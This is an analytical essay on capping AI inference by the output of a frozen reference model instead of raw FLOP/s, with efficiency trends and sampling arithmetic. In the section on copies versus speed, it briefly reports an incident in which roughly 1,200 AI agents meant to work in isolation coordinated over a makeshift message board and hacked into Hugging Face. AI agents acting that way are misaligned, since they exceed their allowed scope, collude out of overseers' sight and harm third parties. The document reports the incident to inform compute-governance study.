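# Capability-indexed limits on AI inference: capping output in units of a fixed reference model

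## Why a fixed FLOP/s cap permits more work each year

A cap on AI inference limits how much computation an AI system may use per second while it runs. Inference means running a finished model. A person or program sends in text, images or data, and the model computes a reply. Training comes first and produces the model by adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) over a very large body of data. Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, which engineers count as floating-point operations, or FLOP. A machine's speed is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s.

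A raw compute cap, the simplest kind, limits every system to a fixed number of FLOP/s. Its known weakness is that the useful work done per operation keeps rising, so the same cap permits more work each year. A capability-indexed limit would instead cap output at that of a set number of copies of one frozen reference model.

### Limiting training and limiting running speed

A limit on training caps total FLOP, so it restricts which models come to exist but not how much they are run afterwards. The owner of a model that complied with the limit can run one copy or a million, and can let each copy work on a problem for a second or a week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that extra computation at this stage also improves the quality of outputs. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, depend on it. A limit on the rate of computation,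 in FLOP/s, addresses this stage.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed both limits together in *How to not build AGI* (2025), a chapter of his online essay *Keep the Future Human*. He mainly wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, which he expects nobody could control. Countries that host AI systems would cap the total computation behind any AI output, including training, at 10^27 FLOP, and the rate at which a system computes its outputs at 10^20 FLOP/s. Operators would have to report to a regulator starting at 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

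Aguirre puts the reporting threshold at very roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running inference, so the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, which is a hundred times higher, corresponds to about 100,000. A machine running at the cap would reach the other ceiling, 10^27 operations, in 10^7 seconds (just under four months), so the two ceilings imply hardware of the same size. A language model needs roughly two operations per active parameter to process each token (a word or piece of a word). With 100 billion active parameters, a system at the cap could in theory process 500 million tokens a second, though real chips fall well short of their rated speed.

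### What an auditor would count

The essay's *Appendixes* define the quantity that the speed limit applies to. The "compute causal graph" of an output, such as a single reply, includes every computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. This covers the inference itself, the training of the model, the preparation of the data, and the work of any other AI model that contributed material. The graph stops where a human has significantly changed the input. The Output Compute is the total computation in the graph. The Inference Compute Rate is how fast that total grows from one output to the next, calculated as the operations spent on the new output divided by the seconds between the two. Training doesn't add to the rate because the total already included it. If a system spends 3 × 10^20 FLOP on a reply and delivers it six seconds after the previous one, it runs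 at 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, half of what the cap allows.

For one network running steadily, Aguirre suggests using the total speed of the computing cluster as a shortcut. This makes the rule practical, since an inspector can count chips, but it slightly changes what the rule covers. A cluster that serves a million unrelated users produces a million separate series of outputs, none of which uses the whole cluster, yet the shortcut treats the cluster as one system. That is probably the better reading for a cap meant to limit the total work a machine can do, and the calculations below use it.

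Aguirre chose computation because outsiders can check it. Unlike software, large stocks of specialised chips can't be copied almost for free or moved easily across borders. He writes that compute can be "easily quantified, accounted, and audited" once good rules exist for doing so. ASML alone makes the machines that etch the relevant chips, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those chips, so verification would need the cooperation of only a handful of companies. The chips could also carry metering features, which the section on enforcement covers. Aguirre wants any outright prohibition to be defined as crisply as possible, and a number of operations per second is much crisper than "dangerous capability".

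A standard would have to specify which numerical precision counts. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, but a B200 is ten times as fast as an H100 only if its speed is measured using much shorter, less precise numbers. This problem is solvable, and much easier than agreeing on how capable a system is.

Aguirre himself raises a harder problem, which is that better algorithms may in time require a lower limit. He calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and he concedes that better algorithms might even make the amount of computation largely irrelevant. Regulators would then need rules based on risk or capability. One of his notes cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If the same held for the most capable systems, he writes, a computation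 limit "would not be a useful one for very long". His appendixes allow the international agency in charge to lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, but they give no rule for how far or how often.

Cheaper hardware is a separate worry, because it makes a cap harder to police without changing what a system running exactly at the cap can do. Aguirre cites a fall of about 30% a year in the price of a given level of performance, which lets more people afford a large cluster.

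### The arithmetic of erosion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls one model more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less training or inference compute. Training efficiency and inference efficiency can change separately, and only inference efficiency matters for a speed limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the two in its model of AI research and defines effective inference compute as M = A × K, where K is raw inference compute and A is inference efficiency. A cap on raw compute fixes K but doesn't restrict A, so M grows at the same rate as A.

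Suppose A triples every year while the cap stays at 10^20 FLOP/s. The cap then permits 3 times the original work after one year, 9 times after two and 27 times after three. Permitted work doubles about every seven and a half months.

To keep permitted work at its original level, the authority would have to cut the cap to about 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s after three years. After a little over four years, the cap would have to fall to 10^18 FLOP/s, the level at which Aguirre's reporting duty begins. By then, a system small enough to avoid reporting could do as much work as a system at the legal maximum could when the cap took effect.

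These multiples cover only tasks that AI systems could already do at the start, done to the same standard. They leave out the things newer models can do that older ones could not.

The gains have several sources. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), which cuts the operations per token. They can build a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. They can also improve the software that runs the model. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that in MLPerf, an industry test of AI hardware, Nvidia claimed 2.7 times the throughput on the model DeepSeek-R1 that it had achieved on the same hardware six months before, and credited software optimisation. A cap based on the cluster's rated speed would not account for this gain. An inspector who counted the operations performed might catch part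 of it, since some of the improvement presumably came from keeping the chips busier.

Hardware can also increase the amount of inference done per FLOP/s. Inference often waits on memory or on communication between chips, so *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) rates chips on those features as well as FLOP/s. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied this index to chip sales and estimated that capacity for agentic inference (AI carrying out tasks of many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. That implies roughly 1.8 times as much inference per FLOP/s.

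### How good is the threefold figure?

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates the threefold yearly gain from prices, because AI companies publish what they charge but seldom publish how many operations a task takes. For models on sale between April 2024 and November 2025, the researchers multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) by the cheapest available price per token, then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time. Among models with the best combinations of score and price, that cost fell between five- and tenfold a year.

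To estimate efficiency gains from prices, Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of competition on profit margins by looking only at open-weight models. Anyone may host these, so their prices should be close to the cost of running them. For these models, the cost of a given score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell 4.6-fold a year. They then divided by the yearly fall in hardware prices, which left an efficiency gain of 3.2-fold a year. The same procedure on a mathematics benchmark gave 3.3-fold.

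The method attributes whatever remains to algorithms, but the remainder could include the effects of thinner margins or fuller servers. The samples are also small. The GPQA-Diamond estimate uses 35 price points and has a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

The estimate depends even more on which models are counted. The threefold figure covers models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Across all the open-weight models in the dataset, the GPQA-Diamond figure is 0.85, a slight worsening, with an interval that includes no change. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a similar split for electricity use. Energy per benchmark point had no detectable trend with release date on any of three hardware platforms, yet the best configurations improved on the oldest by factors of 5, 12 and 32. The typical new model may therefore be no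 more efficient than its predecessors, but the best models matter more for a cap, because an operator at its FLOP/s limit has a strong incentive to switch to the most efficient model available.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of 21,024 posted prices, is the most at odds with a threefold gain. Quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1-fold. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than tokens became cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues also counted the tokens used, so token use alone cannot explain the disagreement. Zhu's data run into 2026, and the slowdown may be recent. If it extends to the most efficient models, a raw compute cap erodes much more slowly than the calculation above implies.

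Benchmarks may overstate the trend. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, before any correction for hardware, but warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. It also suggests that models below some size may never make strong general agents, which would slow the decline.

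Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined the GPQA-Diamond estimate with three others and arrived at about 2.5-fold a year. The other three concern the compute needed for training, so they are only indirect evidence about running costs, and one of them is barely above zero growth. Tadepalli describes the available estimates as differing by an order of magnitude. Three is a fair central figure on thin data, and small differences in the yearly rate compound quickly:

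| Yearly gain | Basis | Work permitted by the same cap after three years | Cap that would hold work constant, in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54× | Low end of the interval in Gundlach and colleagues | 3.7× | 2.7 × 10^19 |
| 2.5× | Pooled estimate in Tadepalli | 16× | 6.4 × 10^18 |
| 3× | Central figure in Gundlach and colleagues | 27× | 3.7 × 10^18 |
| 6.75× | High end of the interval in Gundlach and colleagues | 308× | 3.3 × 10^17 |

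### Lower the number or change the unit

An authority that wants to hold permitted work constant can still use FLOP/s and keep lowering the cap, as Aguirre's agency would. To do this well, it needs to know the rate of progress, and the third-year caps in the table differ by a factor of more than 80 depending on the rate assumed. Cutting the cap too little still lets permitted work grow, while cutting it too much forces operators to idle machines that pose no more risk than before. A single cap also treats all operators alike, even when one gets three times as much work from each operation as another.

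The law could instead cap the amount of work, measured as the output of a fixed number of copies of the reference model. Testers would determine how many FLOP/s each system needs to produce that output. An operator who found a better algorithm would receive a smaller FLOP/s allowance at the next test, so nobody would have to forecast the rate of progress.

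## Counting AI output in units of a reference model

An authority that wants to cap output has to choose a reference model and freeze its weights, along with the software and hardware that run them. If it froze only the weights, the unit would grow whenever somebody wrote faster software for them, as Nvidia did for DeepSeek-R1.

The authority then runs the model on a fixed list of test tasks. A task is accepted if the model completes it to a stated standard of quality within a stated time, such as a software fix that passes a hidden set of checks within ten minutes. Failed attempts and discarded drafts use compute but do not count as accepted tasks. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential scaling, in which a model extends one line of reasoning, from parallel scaling, in which it produces several independent answers and selects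 among them. A system that writes ten answers and submits the best one uses the compute of ten answers to complete one task.

The reference unit is the number of accepted tasks that one running copy of the reference model produces per hour. Suppose one copy, running at 10^15 FLOP/s (about one H100), completes 20 accepted tasks an hour, one after another. Each task takes 1.8 × 10^17 operations. If the law caps an operator at 1,000 reference units, the operator may produce 20,000 accepted tasks an hour.

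### From a test result to a compute allowance

Inspectors can't easily count accepted tasks in a working data centre, where the work is whatever customers ask for. The scheme therefore converts the cap back into FLOP/s, separately for each system. Testers run the system on the same tasks and calculate three quantities:

- rating = accepted tasks per hour ÷ reference unit
- conversion factor = FLOP/s used in the test ÷ rating
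- compute allowance = cap in reference units × conversion factor

Suppose a newer system, tested on 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s of hardware, completes 300 accepted tasks an hour. Its efficiency ratio, the reference model's conversion factor divided by the newer system's, is 3.

| Quantity | Reference model | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s used in the test | 10^15 | 5 × 10^15 |
| Accepted tasks per hour | 20 | 300 |
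| Rating | 1 | 15 |
| Conversion factor, in FLOP/s per unit | 10^15 | 3.3 × 10^14 |
| Compute allowance under a cap of 1,000 units | 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^17 |
| Units delivered under a raw compute cap of 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 3,000 |

An operator that switches to the newer system must leave two thirds of its former compute idle, so it still completes 20,000 tasks an hour. Under the raw compute cap, it would complete 60,000. If a later version raised the efficiency ratio to 9, the allowance would fall to 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s at the next test.

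The calculation assumes that output grows in proportion to compute. This is roughly right for separate tasks, since an operator with twice the hardware can run twice as many copies. But large clusters can often group requests more efficiently than small ones, so a test on a few chips could overstate the compute that a full data centre needs per unit.

The test and the cap also have to count FLOP/s in the same way. According to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* (Shafiq and Biewer, 2026), chips deliver 35–50% of their rated speed on well-optimised workloads and as little as 10–20% on others. Rated speed is probably the better basis, because an inspector can look it up. It also accounts for software that keeps chips busier, because the system then completes more tasks on the same rated hardware and its conversion factor falls. A test result applies only to the combination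 of model, software and hardware that the testers ran, so an operator who changes any of them needs a new test.

### How much of this exists already

Nobody appears to have published a full specification for limiting AI output in units of a reference model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies twenty mechanisms for governing AI while it runs, and none of them states a limit this way. Some could serve as components. Large providers already count the tokens in each request, limit how much each customer can use, and report the results of capability evaluations. Ansari also compares compute thresholds in the EU, the UK and a revoked US executive order, and finds that none of them addresses inference. Capability indexing is therefore a design sketch, and legislators would still have to decide which model to freeze, which tasks to use and how often to test.

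The closest published formula comes from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of how AI automates work. It calculates the number of "digital workers" on a task by dividing the compute available for the task by the compute the task requires. Using a human worker as the unit makes the number easy to understand but very hard to estimate precisely. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that range is about 750 times the bottom, which is too wide to be useful for a legal limit.

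A frozen model is a more stable unit of measurement because testers can rerun it whenever a result is disputed. But a reference unit has no obvious meaning outside the test. A regulator would know that an operator's AI output equals that of 1,000 copies of the reference model, but not how much harm 1,000 copies could do.

A less ambitious option is to cap FLOP/s and have a panel use the conversion factors as evidence each time it revises the cap. The law itself would then not have to mention a reference unit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that an expert panel regularly revise compute thresholds as algorithms improve, and notes that the EU AI Act already lets the European Commission update its training threshold without full parliamentary approval.

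### Tokens and chips as rival units

A cap on tokens per second looks simpler because a regulator would have little new to build. Ansari found that all four providers in the study (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) already record tokens for each request and separate reasoning tokens from answer tokens.

The size of a token varies between model families because each has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The same page can therefore have different token counts under two models, and a developer could lower its token count just by training a model with longer tokens.

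Differences in reasoning length matter more. If the reference model spends 50,000 tokens on an accepted task and a newer system spends 10,000, the newer system can do five times as much work under the same token cap. Epoch AI ran into this problem when it converted tokens into workers. At human thinking speed, or about 240,000 tokens per working day, the 19 trillion tokens a day it attributed to GPT-5 would equal about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which reduces the estimate to 2.4 to 24 million workers. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* also describes tokens per unit of useful work as poorly measured.

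A token also doesn't represent a fixed amount of compute. A model with ten times the active parameters uses about ten times the compute per token, and in the formula that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use, compute per token also grows with the length of the text the model is working from. An operator under a token cap would have good reason to switch to the largest model it could afford, to get more out of each token.

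The other common unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a stock of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and would forbid clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* caps the United States at 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032.

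For chips with the H100's balance of processing speed and memory, this is equivalent to a raw compute cap. A limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents is about 10^18 FLOP/s. Under that limit, the newer system in the example would deliver about 3,000 reference units.

The error can be larger for other chips. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) rates chips on an index that, like Li's, counts memory as well as processing speed. Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of an H100's FLOP/s but scores 0.75 on the index, where an H100 scores 1. AMD's MI308X has under a quarter of the H100's FLOP/s and scores 1.12. An operator limited to 1,000 H100-equivalents by FLOP/s could install some 6,700 H20s, which would count as 5,000 H100s on the index. These scores are projected from specifications, so the real advantage could be smaller and will depend on the workload. A conversion factor measured on H20s would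 include the advantage, whatever its size.

### Many slow copies or one fast copy

A rating measures throughput, the number of tasks completed per hour, but not how long each task takes. *Metrics and evaluations for computational and sustainable AI efficiency* (2025) defines throughput as the number of tasks in a batch divided by the average time that each takes. A thousand copies of the reference model that each take three minutes per task have a rating of 1,000, and so does a single copy that takes 0.18 seconds per task, because both complete 20,000 tasks an hour.

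One fast copy and 1,000 slow copies would perform very differently on a long project. If the project has 20,000 steps and each step depends on the one before, the fast copy finishes in an hour. The slow copies need 1,000 hours, or almost six weeks, because only one of them can work at a time.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, treats running fewer copies and running them more slowly as somewhat equivalent for counting purposes. If each task comes to need 100 times the compute, a company can run a hundredth as many copies or run the same number at a hundredth of the speed, and the "human-days-equivalent" of work is the same. Epoch AI concedes that its worker count also glosses over speed. This is reasonable for an economic estimate, but a safety limit needs to separate the number of copies from their speed.

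Speed probably matters more than the number of copies in a cyberattack, where defenders need time to react, and in research, where one result often decides the next experiment. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that adding researchers brings diminishing returns because they duplicate each other's work or struggle to divide it up. The number of copies matters more when the harm comes from reaching many targets, as with fraud aimed at millions of people. Copies can also work together. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

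No operator today could make one copy of a large model run a thousand times faster, because the model has to produce its tokens in order and memory bandwidth often limits its speed. Smaller differences in speed are realistic. Shafiq and Biewer report that a Groq chip with its memory on the processor itself moves data about 15 times as fast as Nvidia's B200.

An authority could deal with this by adding a separate speed limit. It might bar copies from completing the test tasks more than ten times as fast as the reference model, so each task in the example would have to take at least 18 seconds. The time limit in the definition of an accepted task doesn't help, because it excludes only systems that are too slow.

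### Who has to stay under the cap

The effect of a 1,000-unit cap depends on whose output it limits. If it applies to each AI system, an operator can run fifty systems at 1,000 units each. The formal definition in *Keep the Future Human* is closer to a per-system cap because it measures a single series of outputs, but the paper's shortcut counts the whole cluster.

A cap on each data centre is easier to inspect, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its threshold per cluster. But Ord points out that inference can be spread over different locations much more readily than training, so an operator could get around such a cap by building ten centres of 1,000 units each.

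The operator is the better choice. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) considers caps of this type for training and research, applied either to the total operations an actor uses in a given period or to the hardware it has. A reference-unit cap is closer to the hardware version because it limits a rate, so an operator can't save unused capacity for a burst.

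An operator with several systems would divide the FLOP/s assigned to each by that system's conversion factor and add up the results. With the two systems in the example, it could assign 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s to the reference model and 1.7 × 10^17 to the newer one, for 500 units each. Inspectors would still take measurements at data centres. The law would need rules on common ownership to stop one company from splitting into ten, and it would have to define the operator of rented chips as either the cloud provider or the customer who runs the model.

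### Does output track risk better than operations do?

The case for indexing rests on four premises:

1. Useful output tracks risk better than the number of operations does.
2. Testers can compare the output of different systems on one scale.
3. Test results hold in real use.
4. Inspectors can verify the resulting limit.

The scheme needs all four. If output isn't comparable across systems, the rating is meaningless. If results don't carry over to real use, an operator can respect its allowance and still exceed the cap. Verification will be hard for any limit on inference. Scher and colleagues, whose treaty focuses on training, warn that controls on inference would require "more invasive measures". These difficulties are worth taking on only if output is the better guide to risk.

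There is reason to doubt operations as a measure of risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) is more favourable, though it concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy. It argues that training compute is the best available filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, and regulators can measure it early and verify it from outside. The two positions are compatible, because a filter only has to pick out models for a closer look, while a cap on inference has to hold for years as efficiency improves.

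An output cap best fits the risk Chan and colleagues describe, in which AI systems take over AI research and speed up their own improvement. They estimate that once systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. With research fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand that workforce 100-fold over months or years.

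This growth needs no new chips, so a raw compute cap would not stop it. In the example, a 100-fold gain would take an operator from 1,000 reference units to 100,000 at an unchanged 10^18 FLOP/s. An indexed cap would cut its allowance to 10^16 FLOP/s. Risk would presumably rise even though the number of operations stayed the same. It might rise by much less than 100-fold, since Chan and colleagues also list several things that could hold research back, including tasks that resist automation and the compute needed for experiments.

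Output is a poorer guide to risk when the purpose of the work matters more than its amount. Processing twenty thousand invoices an hour is harmless, but running as many searches for software vulnerabilities may not be. A raw compute cap also ignores purpose, so this weakness is no reason to prefer it. Some proposals limit particular uses instead. Rodriguez and Cox mention a rule that would reserve 80% of a company's compute for serving customers and leave 20% for research and development.

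A more serious objection is that an operator could concentrate its compute on a single problem. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. He suggests that 10,000 times the usual inference might make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^27. An operator in the example could use its whole allowance of 10^18 FLOP/s on one problem for an hour, a total of 3.6 × 10^21 operations, or 20,000 times what the reference model uses on a task.

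Many methods stop improving long before that point, as Ord acknowledges. When they don't, the operator completes only one task in that hour, but the result could be a way to break into software that runs on millions of computers. The number of accepted tasks then doesn't indicate the danger. The compute allowance still limits how much an operator can concentrate in this way, and it limits efficient systems more tightly than a raw compute cap would.

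The premise therefore holds for harms that grow with the amount of AI work, such as runaway research or mass fraud, but not for harms that need only one exceptional result. Preventing the second kind would require a limit on which models exist, like Aguirre's ceiling on training, or direct tests for dangerous abilities.

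## Whether many runs of a weak model equal one run of a strong one

A rating of 15 means that a system counts as equal to 15 copies of the reference model. On tasks that the reference model nearly always completes, this is just a matter of counting completed tasks. On harder tasks, it depends on the assumption that enough attempts by a weak model are worth one attempt by a strong one.

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.01, a model needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. At p = 0.001 it needs 693, and at p = 0 no number of attempts is enough.

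The same probability determines the rating. In the earlier example, one copy of the reference model makes 20 attempts an hour, so on a task with p = 0.01 it succeeds about once every five hours. A newer system that makes 20 attempts an hour and always succeeds has a rating of 100 on this task, or 1/p.

| Reference model's success probability | Attempts for an even chance of success | Rating of an equally fast system that always succeeds |
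|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 1,000 |
| 0 | No number is enough | No finite value |

If the reference model can't do a task, p = 0 and the rating formula divides by zero. The compute allowance falls as the rating rises, so a literal reading would give the newer system an allowance of zero because of that one task. If testers drop the task instead, the newer system's ability to do it doesn't affect the allowance.

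Testers also can't distinguish p = 0 from a small p. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), a researcher ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 32 times, then picked ten problems it had never solved and ran each another 100 times. GPT-5 solved none of them. The 132 straight failures on each problem are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any p up to 2.2%, so a system that always solves the problem could have any rating from 45 to infinity. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it, and 132 attempts would most likely all fail.

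### Failures that repeat

The formula holds only if attempts are independent, which is nearly true of repeated attempts at one task. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, examined five sessions of 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. After adjusting for each problem's difficulty, they found a remaining correlation between attempts of 0.0007, where 1 would mean that all attempts in a session succeed or fail together.

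The formula gives the wrong answer when p is an average over many tasks. Suppose a model always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine. Its average success rate is 0.1, so the formula predicts that ten attempts per task will solve 65% of the tasks. The model actually solves 10%, however many attempts it makes.

Bay and Yearick prove that the formula gives only an upper limit whenever difficulty varies. If the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), the share of unsolved tasks eventually shrinks in proportion to k^−α, where a small α means that many tasks have a p close to zero. With α = 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts.

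Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, provide a real case from competitive programming. On hard problems, models from before September 2024 succeed in 3.8% of attempts. The formula would predict 32% within ten attempts, but these models reach only 7.0%. Newer models solve 27.6% at the first attempt. Anyone relying on the formula would have judged ten old runs slightly better than one new run, when they are actually about a quarter as good. (The newer models include many reasoning models, which presumably use more compute per attempt, so the gap per FLOP is smaller.)

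### Picking out the correct answer

A correct attempt is useful only if someone can recognise it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) separates this problem from producing a correct answer at all. It measures coverage, the share of tasks on which at least one attempt is correct, for up to 10,000 attempts per task.

The best-known result in "Large Language Monkeys" concerns SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. The benchmark's own tests identified the working fixes, and an engineer facing a new bug would not have those tests. On the MATH benchmark, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered each problem many times, and a majority vote or a scoring model chose the final answer. As attempts increased from 100 to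 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which the best selection method chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Bay and Yearick explain why voting stops improving. As attempts accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, more attempts make the vote more likely to return it. In the 256-attempt sessions published by another team, the vote barely improved after about 64 attempts.

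Better selection methods recover much more. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had the small model GPT-5.4 nano write eight fixes for each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They then used further model calls to criticise the fixes and compare them in pairs, without access to the hidden tests. The system fixed 76.4% of the bugs, matching Claude Opus 4.5's published score at a similar cost of just over a dollar per bug.

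| Model and test | One attempt correct | At least one correct | Chosen answer correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 27% | 98% of 10,000-attempt sets | 41% | Brown and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77% | 100% of 10,000-attempt sets | 87% | Bay and Yearick |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 27% | 88% of 256-attempt sets | 45% | Bay and Yearick |
| GPT-5.4 nano, SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 79.0% of 8-attempt sets | 76.4% | Sunkaraneni and colleagues |

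Eight runs of a weak model, plus a selection step, can equal one run of a strong model. But generating sixteen fixes instead of eight raised coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%. In 89% of the tasks the system failed, none of the eight fixes was correct, so no selector could have helped.

Tests can also accept wrong answers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) filtered programs through a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran more thorough tests on those that passed. Among the programs that passed the ordinary tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because their passing programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first tries. Formal proofs avoid this problem, since a proof checker accepts only valid proofs.

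Later work on FrontierMath supports the view that repeated runs help only up to a point. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs, but the gain from each doubling of the number of runs fell from 5.4 percentage points to 1.5. On the hardest tier, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of the problems, the same share as the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, scores 98% on the same tier.

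### Training compute against inference compute

If quality and quantity had a fixed exchange rate, a regulator could adjust for it. The usual estimate is based on Villalobos and Atkinson (2023). Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique for trading between training and inference compute can save about a factor of ten. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, draws on the same work to equate ten times the inference compute with 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute, and adds that the gains often level off after a few more factors of ten.

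*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published scores of models grouped by training compute. Leading models in one group used about 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, while those with ten times the training compute used 111,300. That is a factor of 14, although the post gives it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. The ratio in operations is probably lower than the ratio in tokens, because models with less training compute tend to be smaller and use fewer operations per token.

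In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped improving beyond some number of tokens. This weakens Ord's suggestion that heavy inference could make a 10^24 FLOP model perform like a 10^27 one.

The exchange rate also varies widely between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger of which had nine times the training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much per extra token. On tau2-bench, the smaller one gained more. Brown and colleagues also found that results depended on the task when they gave two Llama models equal numbers of operations. The 8-billion-parameter model had higher coverage than the 70-billion one on three mathematics benchmarks, but the larger model almost always did better on competitive programming. Models from another family, Pythia, solved none of those programming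 problems in 10,000 attempts per problem.

Longer reasoning isn't always the better use of compute either. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that on general multiple-choice tasks, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model reached about the same accuracy as a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model with a fifth of the training compute.

Developers can design a model for repeated attempts from the start. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted scaling laws to 106 small models on eight simple tasks. With a fixed budget of C operations per token, a model with N parameters can make C/(2N) attempts, so a model half the size gets twice as many. The best choice under this budget was a much smaller model trained on much more data than the standard 20 tokens per parameter. The study counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct, so its results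 apply best where answers are easy to check. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026) describes stopping training early and compensating with extra sampling, and reports using up to 92% less training compute with no loss of accuracy.

### Long tasks and missing checks

Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. Suppose a task has 50 steps and every one must be right. A strong model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes correctly in 61% of runs. A weak model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes correctly in 0.5%, and would need about 180 runs to have the same 61% chance of at least one success. If the task had 200 steps, the weak model would need about 200 million runs to match the strong model's chance of success in a single run.

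If the weak model can check each step before moving on, two tries per step raise its reliability from 90% to 99%. It then matches the strong model for at most twice the compute of a single weak run. This kind of checking is sometimes possible for formal proofs and for software with good tests. It usually isn't possible for a business plan or a research programme, because an early mistake may not show for months.

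In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) include this compounding in a model of competition between AI developers. They assume that training and inference compute substitute one for one. They expect cheap models to catch up eventually, but the best-funded models to keep their lead longer on tasks with more steps.

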